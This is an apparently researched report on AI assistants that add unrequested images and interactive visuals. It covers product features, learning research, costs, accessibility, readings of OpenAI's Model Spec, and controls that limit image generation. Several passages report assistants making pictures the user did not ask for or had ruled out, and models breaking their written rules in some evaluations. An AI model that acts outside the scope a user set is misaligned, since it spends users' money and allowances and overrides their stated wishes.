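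Waiting for a request also favors users who are good at writing prompts. In *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences*, Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, argues that people don't think only in words, and that ChatGPT should include visuals when they tell a story better than words alone. Simo gives the example of someone choosing a restaurant, who wants photos as well as a description. One reader replied that their father had never worked out what to type to get what he wanted.

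The threshold formula, p > a / (a + b), also supports this argument. For a proactive visual, p is better read as the probability that the visual would help, whether or not the user had thought of it. If the reply also answers fully in text, an unneeded diagram may do little harm, because the user can scroll past it. If an unneeded diagram is a fifth as bad as a missing one (a = 0.2 and b = 1), the threshold is about 0.17, so the assistant should add the diagram even if four in five users would get nothing from it.

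This reasoning assumes that the assistant can tell when a diagram would help, and that an unneeded one does almost no harm. But an assistant usually has only the typed message and can't see a puzzled face, as a physiotherapist can. Another of Simo's readers worried that an assistant may remove difficulties that were helping someone learn. A pupil may learn more from having to sketch the Moon's orbit than from looking at a finished diagram.

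Unrequested diagrams are also much easier to justify than unrequested generated scenes. Every line in a diagram of the Moon's phases represents something the user needs to understand, while a painting of moonlight on a lake doesn't explain the phases at all.

### Visual answers in ChatGPT

In late 2025, OpenAI began adding more web images to ChatGPT's answers about people, places and products. Goodwin reports in *ChatGPT adds more images to answers* that the images appear when they add clarity, next to the most relevant text, and that users can click an image to see its source. OpenAI rolled them out to all plans, initially only for answers from GPT-5.1. Goodwin advises readers in search marketing to think about how their own images will appear in ChatGPT, so marketers also have an interest in illustrated answers.

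OpenAI later added smaller visual features to ChatGPT. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT With Top Stories & More Visual Knowledge Panels* (2026) describes quick visuals for everyday questions, such as a team's latest statistics or a unit conversion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list interactive modules for more than 70 mathematics and science topics, introduced on March 10, 2026. Someone who asks how the ideal gas law works can change the variables and see the effect on a graph.

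On October 7, 2026, OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI, which lets GPT-6 combine text, visuals and interactive elements in one reply, including side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators and games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that the model adds these "when useful", without a special prompt, and can still answer in ordinary text. The feature is therefore on by default for users whose plan and app support it.

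Hindustan Times' *OpenAI gives GPT-6 an Intelligent UI to dial up chatbot’s interactive outputs* reports that OpenAI built a library of ready-made interface parts, along with software that displays them while the model is still writing. The company then trained GPT-6 to arrange the parts and to recognize when a simple text reply is enough. During training, OpenAI evaluated the interfaces for clarity, usefulness and completeness. Usefulness matters most here, because a calculator can be clear and complete but still not useful to someone who only wanted a number. OpenAI expects the model's design judgment to improve over time.

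According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила обновление Intelligent UI для ChatGPT*, product manager Aarush Selvan said that the designers of Intelligent UI worked out when charts and buttons help and when they start to overload the interface. One demonstration was a diagram of a slug's anatomy, with buttons for learning more about each part. Another was a calculator that showed how much of a person's after-tax income would go on rent in San Francisco.

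Most of these visuals are interface elements that the user can operate, and few need a generated image. Expansión's *ChatGPT estrena interfaz visual* (2026) reports that Selvan told journalists pictures can come from the web, or ChatGPT can create them in very specific cases, such as explaining a phenomenon with graphics. But OpenAI may have used generated images more freely in its demonstrations. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI vrea să schimbe cum răspunde ChatGPT* (2026), drawing on a Gizmodo report, describes a plan for a roast lamb dinner with a picture of each dish, and the pictures appear to come from OpenAI's image model.

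If a user asked only for a dinner plan, those pictures would be unrequested images. They might help someone choose between dishes, though they would show food that nobody had cooked from these recipes. The plan also had a button for changing the number of guests, and its automatic adjustment of the ingredient quantities seems more useful to a cook than the pictures.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT just changed how it works with 'Intelligent UI'* called the feature one of the best ChatGPT upgrades in a while. In one test, the reviewer told ChatGPT that they were 55 and saved £500 a month, and asked how much they could save for retirement. ChatGPT replied with a calculator in which the reviewer could change the retirement age, monthly savings and assumed growth rate.

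This is a good example of a visual that the user didn't request but would probably want, because the question has no single answer. Ignoring any existing savings, the total after n monthly payments is:

500 · [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] / r

Here r is the monthly growth rate. Someone who retires at 67 makes 144 payments, which grow to about £87,000 at 3% a year and about £112,000 at 7%. A written answer could give both figures, but covering every possible retirement age would make it much longer.

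The other tests are weaker evidence that ChatGPT adds visuals at the right times. The reviewer asked it to "show me" how a seven-speed bike's gears work, and said they wanted to adjust the priorities in a laptop comparison. Both messages come close to requesting a visual. When the reviewer asked for a three-day Tokyo itinerary, ChatGPT included many images and a map, but it added a budget slider, which the reviewer found useful, only after they asked to adjust the budget.

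Some users want fewer visuals. Zon.it's *Come togliere grafici e pulsanti dalle risposte di ChatGPT con GPT-6* (2026) explains how to reduce them, although users can't remove them entirely. It suggests that visuals may be a nuisance when someone is copying text into a document or reading on a small screen. Zon.it evidently expected some demand for plainer answers, but the guide doesn't show how many people want them.

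### Claude, Gemini and Fin

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has added charts and diagrams to its replies since March 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* (2026) gives the example of a question about compound interest, which Claude answers with a curve the user can adjust. The feature is on by default, and Anthropic's *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork* says Claude "decides when a visual would help".

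Claude builds its charts and diagrams with code, as it would a web page. They aren't photos or illustrations, so they don't count as unrequested images, even when Claude adds them unasked. According to Engadget's *Claude can now generate charts and diagrams*, Anthropic compares the feature to giving Claude its own whiteboard. The visuals may change or disappear as the conversation continues, unless the user saves them.

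Claude's approach to adding unrequested visuals is cautious because it avoids invented photorealistic scenes. Anthropic warns that the quality of the visuals will vary and that Claude may not draw one when the user expects it.

Google introduced a similar feature, which it calls a generative interface, with Gemini 3 in November 2025. One experimental version lays out an answer like a magazine page with photos, and the other creates a small interactive page for the user's question. According to Gizmodo, as reported by HotNews.ro, the feature attracted much interest but doesn't seem to have set Google apart much from its rivals. A text that may be an earlier Gemini model's system prompt includes an instruction to illustrate stories even when the user hasn't asked for images.

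A business that uses an assistant to answer its customers may want plain text too. In *How to turn off images in AI responses* (2026), a customer of the software company Intercom complains that Intercom's support assistant, Fin, automatically adds up to three existing images from the business's help pages to a reply. The images are supposed to be relevant, but the customer wants only text. Another forum member replies that this is a common wish.

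### What pictures do for learning

Researchers have compared illustrated text with text alone for decades. They usually give each version of a lesson to a different group, test both groups, and divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is called an effect size.

*Do You Get the Picture?* (Guo et al., 2020) combined 39 experimental studies of graphics and reading comprehension. Graphics improved comprehension, with an effect size of 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, an average reader with graphics would do better than about 65% of readers without them.

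*Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, 2009) reports a much larger benefit, with a median effect size of 1.39 across 11 experiments that tested whether people could use what they had learned to solve new problems. The lessons explained how things like brakes and pumps work to people who mostly knew little about them, using pictures designed to match the words. An assistant that draws a good diagram for a beginner might achieve something similar, but 0.39 is a safer estimate for graphics in general.

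Diagrams help partly because they save the reader from searching. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, point out that a diagram puts related information in the same place. A written description of a pump may mention a valve in one sentence and the pipe beside it four sentences later, so the reader has to remember one while looking for the other.

Pictures can also make learning worse. A "seductive detail" is an interesting but irrelevant addition to a lesson, such as a photo of a lightning victim in a lesson on how lightning forms. *A Review of Research and a Meta-Analysis of the Seductive Detail Effect* (Rey, 2012) found that such details reduced how much people remembered by an effect size of 0.30 and their ability to apply what they learned by 0.48. *Keep It Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) combined results from more than 7,000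 learners and found an overall reduction of 0.33.

These figures undermine the assumption that an unneeded picture is almost harmless. If a relevant picture improves learning by 0.39 and an irrelevant one reduces it by 0.33, the threshold is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.39), or about 0.46. Adding a picture then helps on average only if it is relevant nearly half the time. The threshold was only 0.17 with a = 0.2 and b = 1.

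The 0.46 figure is a rough estimate because the two results come from different lessons, the seductive details included text as well as pictures, and a dull irrelevant picture may distract less than an interesting one. The experiments also measured learning, which matters little to someone who is converting cups to milliliters. But for explanations, where the case for unrequested images is strongest, an assistant seems to need much better judgment than the first calculation suggested. Ma and colleagues found that AI systems often favor decorative figures in research reports, which is some reason to doubt that assistants have this judgment.

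People may not notice when a picture fails to help them. In *When Graphics Improve Liking but Not Learning from Online Lessons*, Sung and Mayer (2012) gave students a lesson with relevant graphics, interesting but irrelevant graphics, decorative graphics, or no graphics. Students who saw any kind of graphic were more satisfied than those who saw none, but only those who saw relevant graphics did better on a test of what they remembered.

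That is a problem for recent studies of assistants, because they mostly measure what people prefer. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) at Google had people compare pages a model designed to answer a question with the model's ordinary formatted text. People overwhelmingly preferred the designed pages when generation time was ignored. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) reports that people preferred a custom interface to a conversational reply in more than 70% of cases.

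Both results are good evidence that people like visual answers, and they fit TechRadar's enthusiasm. However, Sung and Mayer's students would have produced a similar result for decorative graphics. A better experiment would give people a real task, such as choosing a savings plan, and measure how well they did it with each kind of answer. If developers train an assistant on preferences alone, it may learn to add pictures that people enjoy but don't learn from.

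### What makes a visual helpful or intrusive

An image helps only if it is relevant to what the user is trying to do, and matching the subject is not enough. A photo of a temple can help a user who is still deciding which of Tokyo's temples to visit. For a user who has already chosen and wants to know the opening hours, it just pushes the answer down the screen.

A neat visual can make a weak answer look well founded, so accuracy is important. In TechRadar's laptop comparison, the battery life of one model was only an estimate, which a slider doesn't make more accurate, and the reviewer would have checked the specifications before buying. A retirement calculator with correct arithmetic can still mislead someone if it ignores inflation, as the formula above does.

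The assistant should also give the full answer in text. The picture of resting dough was useless mainly because it replaced the explanation. If it had appeared below three good sentences about yeast and gluten, it would have been a minor annoyance. Text also helps users who can't see the visual. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude's custom visuals don't display in its phone apps, so a user who opens the conversation on a phone may see only the text. Screen reader users could have the same problem with a diagram that has no description.

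An image does less harm if the user can easily ignore it. A small diagram at the end of a reply is easier to skip than a large picture at the top. But *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2018) found that people learn better when words and related pictures are close together, with an effect size of 0.63. When a diagram is very likely to help, the assistant should therefore put it beside the relevant sentence. When the benefit is less certain, it could put the diagram at the end or just offer to draw one.

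### A paper plane, a bereavement and a two-line summary

Engadget suggests asking Claude for the best way to fold a paper plane, and reports that Claude can now show each step of a design called the Nakamura lock. The user didn't ask for a drawing, but "fold the corners to the center line" is easy to misread, and a diagram can show which corners and which line. Numbered steps should accompany the drawings to help phone users and to let readers check the drawings against the text.

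The kind of visual matters. A generated photo of a finished paper plane would look good but wouldn't show the user how to fold one. A diagram with a fold in the wrong place would be worse, because the user would follow it and might blame themselves when the plane didn't work.

Suppose someone writes that their mother died last week and they can't sleep. A picture of a candle, a sunset or an elderly woman in a garden would give them no information, and the woman wouldn't be their mother. If the assistant drew a flowchart of the "stages of grief", it would be treating the message as a question about psychology, when the person may mainly want a kind reply.

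In this case, an inappropriate picture could make the user feel that the assistant hadn't understood them at all, and scrolling past it wouldn't undo that. If this is ten times as bad as leaving out a picture that would have helped, the assistant should add one only if it is more than 91% sure that it would help. It can't be that sure from one message. But if the user later asks how to arrange photos for the funeral, a simple sketch of a display board might be welcome.

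The third user pastes in a long sales report and asks for a two-line summary. Adding a chart of monthly sales would be a mistake, even if it were accurate, relevant and better than the summary at showing the trend, because the user has said how long the reply should be and may be about to paste it into an email. Offering to draw the chart would also make the reply longer than the user asked for.

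## What does an unrequested image cost, and do developers' rules forbid it?

An unrequested chart under a two-line summary makes the user scroll for a moment. A picture that replaces the answer wastes more of the user's time, and whoever runs the app pays for the image.

### The price of a picture and of a paragraph

Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay for each token the model reads (input) and writes (output). According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. Answering the question about bread dough might take 1,500 input tokens, mostly the developer's instructions, and 200 output tokens. That would cost half a cent with GPT-6.1 Sol and a fortieth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna.

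OpenAI also charges for images by the token, so a picture's price depends on its size and quality. The GPT-Image-2.5 models have the same token rates as GPT Image 2 but add two quality settings, "xhigh" and "max", which presumably use more tokens. Older prices give a rough idea of the total. When OpenAI first sold a GPT Image model to developers, in April 2025, it estimated that a square picture would cost about 2, 7 or 19 cents, depending on quality. Later that year, Google charged about 4 cents for an image from the first Nano Banana. At 5 cents, a picture costs as much as ten dough answers from GPT-6.1 Sol or 200 from GPT-6 Luna.

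Unwanted pictures can also use up a developer's budget before the month is over, leaving the app unable to answer anyone. Since July 2026, developers have been able to set a hard monthly spending limit, and OpenAI rejects their requests once they reach it. A $50 limit would cover 10,000 of the GPT-6.1 Sol answers but only 1,000 pictures.

People who use ChatGPT itself don't pay for each picture, but their plan may limit how many they can make. If a free plan allows three images a day and counts the unwanted ones, an unrequested picture of resting dough leaves only two for someone who needs three for a presentation.

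### One wrong picture, step by step

Suppose a baking app uses GPT-6.1 Sol with an image tool, and the model answers the dough question with a picture and a one-line caption. The user then asks again and gets the explanation. The token prices below are OpenAI's, but the 5-cent image price, the token counts and the times are assumptions.

| Step | Cost in cents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads 1,500 tokens and writes a 100-token image prompt | 0.40 | 2 |
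| The generator makes the picture | 5.00 | 20 |
| The model reads 1,600 tokens and writes a 20-token caption | 0.34 | 1 |
| The user looks at the picture and asks again | 0 | 12 |
| The model reads 1,650 tokens and writes a 200-token answer | 0.53 | 5 |
| Total | 6.27 | 40 |

A text answer would have cost 0.5 cents and taken five seconds, so the mistake added about 5.8 cents and 35 seconds. The true cost is slightly higher, because the model may have to process the image again on later turns. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, 35 seconds is worth about 19 cents, more than three times the extra money.

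If the app answers 100,000 such questions a month and makes this mistake on 1% of them, its bill rises from $500 to about $558, and its users lose almost ten hours in total.

These figures also give a rough threshold for making an image. An unwanted image costs about 25 cents in money and time. If the user wanted a picture and got text, the cost is about 10 cents, because the user loses about 17 seconds and the app pays for one needless answer. The assistant should therefore replace a text answer with a picture only if the probability that the user wants one is above 25 / (25 + 10), or about 71%.

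A developer that considered only its own costs would set the threshold even higher, at about 0.92, because a needless picture costs it 5.8 cents and a needless text answer only 0.5 cents. Developers that pay for each picture therefore have a financial reason to generate pictures less often than their users would like, so saving money is unlikely to explain why an app generates them too often.

If the picture appears below a complete text answer, the app still pays more than 5 cents, but the user may lose only two seconds, worth about a cent. An unneeded picture then costs about as much as having to ask for a missing one, and the threshold falls to about one half. If the user has to wait for the picture before the explanation appears, most of the delay returns.

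### Energy and screen readers

Making a picture generally takes far more energy than writing a short text. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) found that openly available models used an average of about 2.9 kilowatt-hours to generate 1,000 images and about 0.047 to generate 1,000 pieces of text, a ratio of roughly 60. At that rate, one unwanted picture takes about 3 watt-hours, a fraction of a phone charge. The models tested are now old, and hardware and image generators have changed a great deal, so a current commercial assistant could use much more or much less. The energy is negligible for one user and matters mainly because assistants make billions of pictures.

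Unrequested images may cause the most trouble for people who can't see them. A screen reader reads a page's text aloud, and when it reaches an image, it reads a description if the app has supplied one. Otherwise, it may announce only that there is an image. A blind user who asks about dough would then hear "Here is your resting dough!" and nothing about yeast. They may have to ask what the picture shows before learning that it doesn't answer their question, which a sighted user can see at a glance.

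A good description helps, but it takes time to hear. Sighted readers can skip a decorative picture without thinking, while a screen reader user has to listen to at least the start of the description to know whether it matters. Words inside a generated infographic are a further problem because the screen reader treats them as part of the picture. The GPT-Image-2.6 models, which OpenAI released to developers on November 4, 2026, can produce SVG files, which can store labels as text. This might make some diagrams easier to read aloud if the model and the app both use the format that way.

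### What the Model Spec requires

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec twice since the summer. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update covered relationships with teenagers, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clarified what a model should do when a request is based on a false premise. The last change is relevant to requests to restore a photo that isn't there, but none of these changes deals directly with unrequested images.

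OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version adds guidance on using context and removes much of the detailed guidance on style. Three principles in the new version are relevant to unrequested images.

One guideline in the new text is to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. A passage that thezvi quotes warns equally against a model that obeys only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings if it can. When it sees an opportunity the user might want but hasn't mentioned, it should check with them.

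In September 2025, OpenAI introduced the principle that an assistant should stay within an agreed scope, comparing it to a consultant working under a contract. The assistant may act only on what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including "permitted actions, subgoals, and costs". The October 2025 version of the Model Spec notes that even generating tokens may "consume the user's time and money", so costs can matter even when the assistant only writes.

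OpenAI mostly illustrates this principle with larger tasks. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new text in which the model has to book a business trip to London. The model must first propose limits, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user.

The third principle is to control side effects and tell the user about them. In its 2025 summary, OpenAI asked models to prefer reversible actions and cause as little disruption as possible. The October 2026 revision moved this principle from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, which OpenAI says users and developers can override only explicitly. Someone can therefore accept the side effects of extra pictures by telling the assistant to illustrate whatever it likes, but not merely by seeming to enjoy the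 pictures. thezvi regrets the change but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it made no practical difference.

The Model Spec can support either a strict reading, in which an unrequested image goes beyond what the user agreed to, or a lenient one, in which it is an ordinary attempt to be helpful.

### The strict reading

On the strict reading, someone who asks why dough has to rest has agreed to an explanation, but not to having a separate program make a picture, waiting for it, or losing part of their image allowance. The assistant may predict that the user would like a picture, but OpenAI tells its models not to treat a prediction about what a user may eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

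That sentence comes from a passage about more serious matters, such as an angry email the user might regret sending. In such cases, the model can mention the risk and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't decide for them. The equivalent for pictures is offering to make one, which also fits the rule about checking before pursuing a new opportunity.

The October 2025 text also treats a misunderstood task as a source of risk. Its example is a user who asks the assistant to clean up their desktop and loses all their files. A picture of dough is a very mild case of the same error, acting on an unchecked guess about the task. To prevent such errors, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, as making a picture clearly does.

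This reading would rule out too much. Every answer includes things the user didn't list, such as an example, a caveat or a table, and each takes tokens and reading time. If the user had to agree to all of them, the assistant could hardly answer anything. The strict reading therefore needs a reason to treat a picture differently from a table. One reason is price, since a picture may cost ten times as much as the whole answer. Another is that a picture, unlike a table, can use up an image allowance.

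### The lenient reading

On the lenient reading, a picture is part of how the assistant answers, like a list or a heading, and doesn't need separate permission. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says models should fill in details that a request leaves open, while keeping side effects under control. Whether to explain the Moon's phases with a diagram could be one of those details. A user can also agree to a picture implicitly, just as someone who asks a teacher to explain the phases agrees to a sketch.

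The October 2026 revision gives this reading some support. According to Infobae, OpenAI dropped most of its style rules because it thinks the form of an answer should suit the individual user, judging by their comments and the context. If pictures are a matter of form, the assistant may infer from context that a user would like one. The rule about ambiguity also supports this reading, since an assistant that answered "Create a Viking ship for my novel" with both a paragraph and a picture would cover both meanings.

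The charge, the delay and the used allowance are side effects of making an unrequested picture, and scrolling past it doesn't undo them. The picture itself is a small effect, since it does nothing irreversible and the user can ignore it. Arguably it isn't a side effect, because the model set out to produce it. thezvi makes a similar point about the Model Spec's wording, which requires models to treat side effects as real even in a test but doesn't mention direct effects.

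Even the lenient reading doesn't allow every unrequested image. OpenAI wants a model to use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of the current request. A user who asked for ten pictures last week hasn't asked for one today, and a model should respect the length a user sets by asking for two lines. The lenient reading also doesn't allow a picture that replaces the answer, because that reply fails to help the user under any interpretation of the question.

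The two readings therefore disagree about fewer cases than one might expect:

| Case | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of dough replaces the explanation | Oversteps | Fails to answer the question |
| A small diagram follows a full explanation of the Moon's phases | Should have been an offer | Acceptable |
| "Create a Viking ship for my novel" | Ask first | Ask, or supply a paragraph and a picture |
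| "Now the dragon", after two requested pictures | Image | Image |
| "Text only. Describe the ship" | No image | No image |

The readings differ only on the diagram and the ambiguous request. For the diagram, the lenient reading is more convincing if the text comes first and the picture doesn't count against an allowance. Calling that a breach of an agreement stretches a principle meant for agents that spend real money. For the ambiguous request, asking is better because a question takes the novelist a few seconds, while a needless picture costs the app 5 cents and may use up part of the novelist's allowance.

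### When the user has said "no images"

Both readings forbid an image when the user has explicitly ruled one out. A user who writes "text only" has set the scope and left no unstated wish to infer. If the assistant has good reason to think a diagram would help, it can say so in a sentence, but it may not draw one, just as it may not exceed the budget for the London trip because a better hotel has become available.

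Under the October 2026 text, a model also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. An assistant told not to make images therefore can't justify one by saying that a separate image generator drew it. Drawing the same scene with code would also break the rule if the user plainly wanted only words.

Prohibitions still need some interpretation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. Clubic reports that if the user later wants a chocolate dessert, the model should ask them to confirm before placing the order. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask, because the rule wasn't meant to cover those.

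The cupcake example gives an assistant no reason to assume that a user who said "no images" objected only to decorative pictures and would accept a diagram. The model in that example interpreted the old rule narrowly to carry out the parent's new, explicit request for cupcakes, whereas this user has not asked for a diagram.

The Model Spec permits an image against the user's wishes in one situation, when the developer has asked for it, because developers outrank users. If a company that makes picture books for children has told the assistant to illustrate every page, a child who types "no pictures" may get them anyway. The assistant should still consider what the developer meant. A developer who wrote "illustrate every answer" for a homework app probably wanted to make the answers clearer, not to force pictures on a pupil who had declined them.

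OpenAI treats text that a user pastes in as information, not as instructions, unless the user or developer indicates that the model should act on it. If someone asks for a grammar check on an email that contains "Please draw me a map", the assistant should correct the email without drawing anything.

### Anthropic's constitution and Google's guidance

Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving exactly one word to someone who asks for a word that means happy would be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the argument changed, so changing it would be too liberal.

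By this standard, adding an illustration to the corrected essay would also be too liberal. It would be too literal to refuse to show anything to someone who asks what rested dough looks like just because they didn't type the word "picture". The constitution also tells Claude not to assume too much about what people "really" want and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, which is very close to OpenAI's position.

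The two documents differ more in method. thezvi describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. A rule is easier to test, because anyone can check whether an assistant made an image after being told not to. Judgment is more useful for the Moon diagram, where both companies leave the decision to the model.

Google's public account of how the Gemini app should behave is much shorter. Google wants Gemini to follow users' directions and adapt to their needs. These aims conflict when an assistant is deciding whether to add a picture, and the account doesn't explain how to choose between them. Google also advises developers to name the output they want, which makes the person writing the prompt partly responsible for preventing unwanted images. That advice does little for the Gemini users who asked for text and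 still got pictures.

### What OpenAI's evaluations measured

OpenAI's models don't always follow the company's rules for them, the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, in 87%.

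None of those failures was an unrequested image, because the tests cover only text. OpenAI has other, internal evaluations for images and agents. In the closest published example, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user then asks for three to choose from. The model passes only if it replies with one haiku. Adding two more is the same kind of mistake as adding a picture after being told "text only", though a model that passes the haiku test may still fail with images.

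Reasoning before answering may help a model recognize that an instruction rules something out. GPT-5 Thinking complied more often than GPT-5 Instant, which scored 82%. The gap was smaller between the later models GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%) and GPT-5.3 Instant (84%), and these also come from different releases, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

The scores are a poor guide to how often users meet a problem, because Guo and Wolfe didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how common such situations are. GPT-5 also helped write the tests, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, although people reviewed every prompt and checked the grading rules against sample answers. Since then, OpenAI has moved ChatGPT to GPT-6 and rewritten the Model Spec.

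Guo and Wolfe plan to add tests with images, tool use and longer conversations. Their format would work well for testing unrequested images, because each conversation comes with a short rule for what counts as compliance.

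## What can tie image generation to the user's request?

In OpenAI's tests, its recent models broke the company's written rules in more than one conversation in ten. A developer who must be sure that no unwanted picture appears therefore can't rely on a written rule alone. The surest control is to give the model no way to make images. Looser controls keep the assistant more useful but are less certain to work.

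### Taking the image tool away

A chat model can call an image generator only if the developer has made one available. With OpenRouter's image tool, for example, the developer has to include the tool in the list sent with the API request. Without it, the model can still describe a picture but can't send the description to a generator. Leaving the tool out prevents unrequested images for every message and costs nothing. But it also prevents the model from fulfilling real requests for pictures, so it suits a legal search service better than a general assistant.

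Because the app sends the list of tools with each request, a developer can include the generator on some turns and omit it on others. OpenAI's tool_choice parameter offers finer control. Its image documentation gives the value that forces a picture, and its function-calling guide describes the rest:

| Value of tool_choice | What the model may do | Effect on images |
|---|---|---|
| auto (the default) | Call any listed tool, or none | The model decides |
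| none | Call no tools | No image |
| required | Call at least one listed tool | Always an image, if the generator is the only tool |
| image_generation | Call the image generator | Always an image |
| a list of allowed tools | Call only the tools on that shorter list | No image, if the list omits the generator |

Two of these values can cause unrequested images. Suppose an app has a "Draw" button that sets tool_choice to image_generation, and the developer forgets to reset it afterward. The user gets a picture of a leaf, asks why leaves are green, and gets another picture. Improving the model's judgment would not prevent this, because the setting forces it to generate an image.

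The list of allowed tools is useful for an assistant that also needs a calculator or a web search, because setting tool_choice to "none" would disable those too. Leaving the image generator off the allowed list blocks only that tool. The developer can keep the full list of tools unchanged, which makes it cheaper for OpenAI to process the same opening text again.

A model that generates images natively has no image tool to remove. In Google's Gemini API, the developer can instead use the responseModalities setting to list the kinds of output a reply may contain, such as text alone or text with images. Each model supports only certain combinations, and the API returns an error for the others. If an image model doesn't accept text alone, the developer can send the conversation to a Gemini model that outputs only text. According to one reply to the Brazilian student in *Gemini as a research subject*,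 only Google's image models can generate images. That helps developers, who choose the model by name, more than it helps someone using the Gemini app.

OpenAI's image tool also has an action setting, which controls whether a call produces a new picture or edits an existing one, but not whether the assistant draws at all. The setting could still prevent an invented "restoration" of a photo that the user forgot to attach. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a call with action set to "edit" returns an error if the conversation contains no image. A photo-restoration app could use that setting and tell the user that the file is missing. A blank white image would not cause an error, because it is still an image.

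### Buttons and confirmation steps

An app can also generate images only when the user taps a button. OpenAI offers developers two interfaces for image generation. The Responses API lets a chat model call the generator during a conversation, while the Image API takes a prompt and returns a picture. To make the tap necessary, a developer can give the chat model no image tool and have the button send the user's description to the Image API.

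This arrangement handles implied requests badly. A request like "Now the dragon" would reach the Image API without the earlier pictures of the knight and the wizard, so the dragon might come back in a completely different style. The developer would have to send the earlier pictures too, or have the chat model write a fuller description for the user to approve.

ChatGPT has had a control that looks similar. In September 2025, its Tools menu included "Create an image", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Makeover*. Choosing it put a blue label beside the message box, and tapping an x ended the mode. ChatGPT now has a separate Images area, but users can still ask for a picture in any conversation, according to OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*. Such a mode helps people who want a picture, but it prevents unrequested ones only if the assistant can't generate images outside it.

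A user of Venice AI, another chat service, complained in *Allow the disabling of Image Generation in Chat* that the assistant drew pictures in response to story prompts in ordinary chat. These pictures used up the user's image allowance. The user wanted a switch to turn off image generation in chat, and said they would go to the service's image section if they wanted an image.

A confirmation step lets the model suggest a picture and leaves the decision to the user. It takes some work to build. With OpenAI's and OpenRouter's built-in tools, the generator runs as soon as the model calls it, so the app has no opportunity to ask. The developer can instead define a function, perhaps called propose_image, that only passes a description to the app. The model stops after calling it, the app shows a "Draw this?" button, and nobody pays for a picture until the user taps it. (ChatGPT may ask questions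 when someone starts an image from a template, but these concern details such as style. The user has already decided to make a picture.)

Whether asking for confirmation is worthwhile depends on how often the model generates unwanted images. In the baking-app example, a picture that replaced the answer delayed the user by 35 seconds. If a tap takes three seconds, asking every time saves users time when more than about 9% of the images would be unwanted. In the earlier example of an assistant with a 3% false-trigger rate, 37.5% of the images were unwanted, so asking would save far more time than it took. In a design app where 99% of the images are wanted, it would slow users down.

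### What users can switch off

OpenAI's help pages don't describe a setting that turns off generated images in an adult's ordinary ChatGPT account. As of early December 2026, the closest setting is on the website, under Settings > Personalization > Visual answers. Choosing "Simple" reduces visual elements, but OpenAI warns that some may still appear and that this isn't a text-only mode. An October version of the page called the control "Layout and visuals" and told users to turn it off, though OpenAI said this would also only reduce visuals, so charts could still appear.

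OpenAI describes the setting as part of Intelligent UI, and it may have no effect on the image generator. Phone users may not have the setting, since Zon.it found no mention of an equivalent in the iPhone or Android apps.

One way around this for ChatGPT users who always want text is to build a custom GPT with Image Generation turned off under Capabilities. A custom GPT can make pictures only if its owner has enabled that option. Turning it off would have worked for the owner of the healthcare GPT that produced a musical landscape if the model itself had made the picture.

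The other way is to pick a model that lacks the feature. Earlier this year, OpenAI listed image generation as unavailable with GPT-5.5 Pro, along with memory, apps and Canvas, which is a lot to lose just to avoid unwanted images. That model's replacement, GPT-6 Pro, leaves out Intelligent UI, but the only personal plans that include GPT-6 Pro cost $100 a month or more.

Some people can switch visuals off for others. A parent may be able to stop a linked teenager's account from creating or editing images, though OpenAI describes no such control for the parent's own account. Companies on the Enterprise plan control whether their staff get Intelligent UI, according to OpenAI's release notes. It isn't clear whether an administrator can remove Intelligent UI without also losing GPT-6.

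The evidence is thinner for Gemini. YingTu's *How to Stop Gemini from Using Nano Banana* (2026), an independent guide published in May, found no confirmed setting for turning off image generation in personal accounts. It advises starting a new chat, asking for text only, and removing any attached images and image verbs from the message. It also mentions administrator controls in Workspace, Google's product for organizations. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* suggests starting image prompts with "draw", "generate" or "create", so avoiding those words is sensible when you want text, although this is awkward for requests such as "create a lesson plan".

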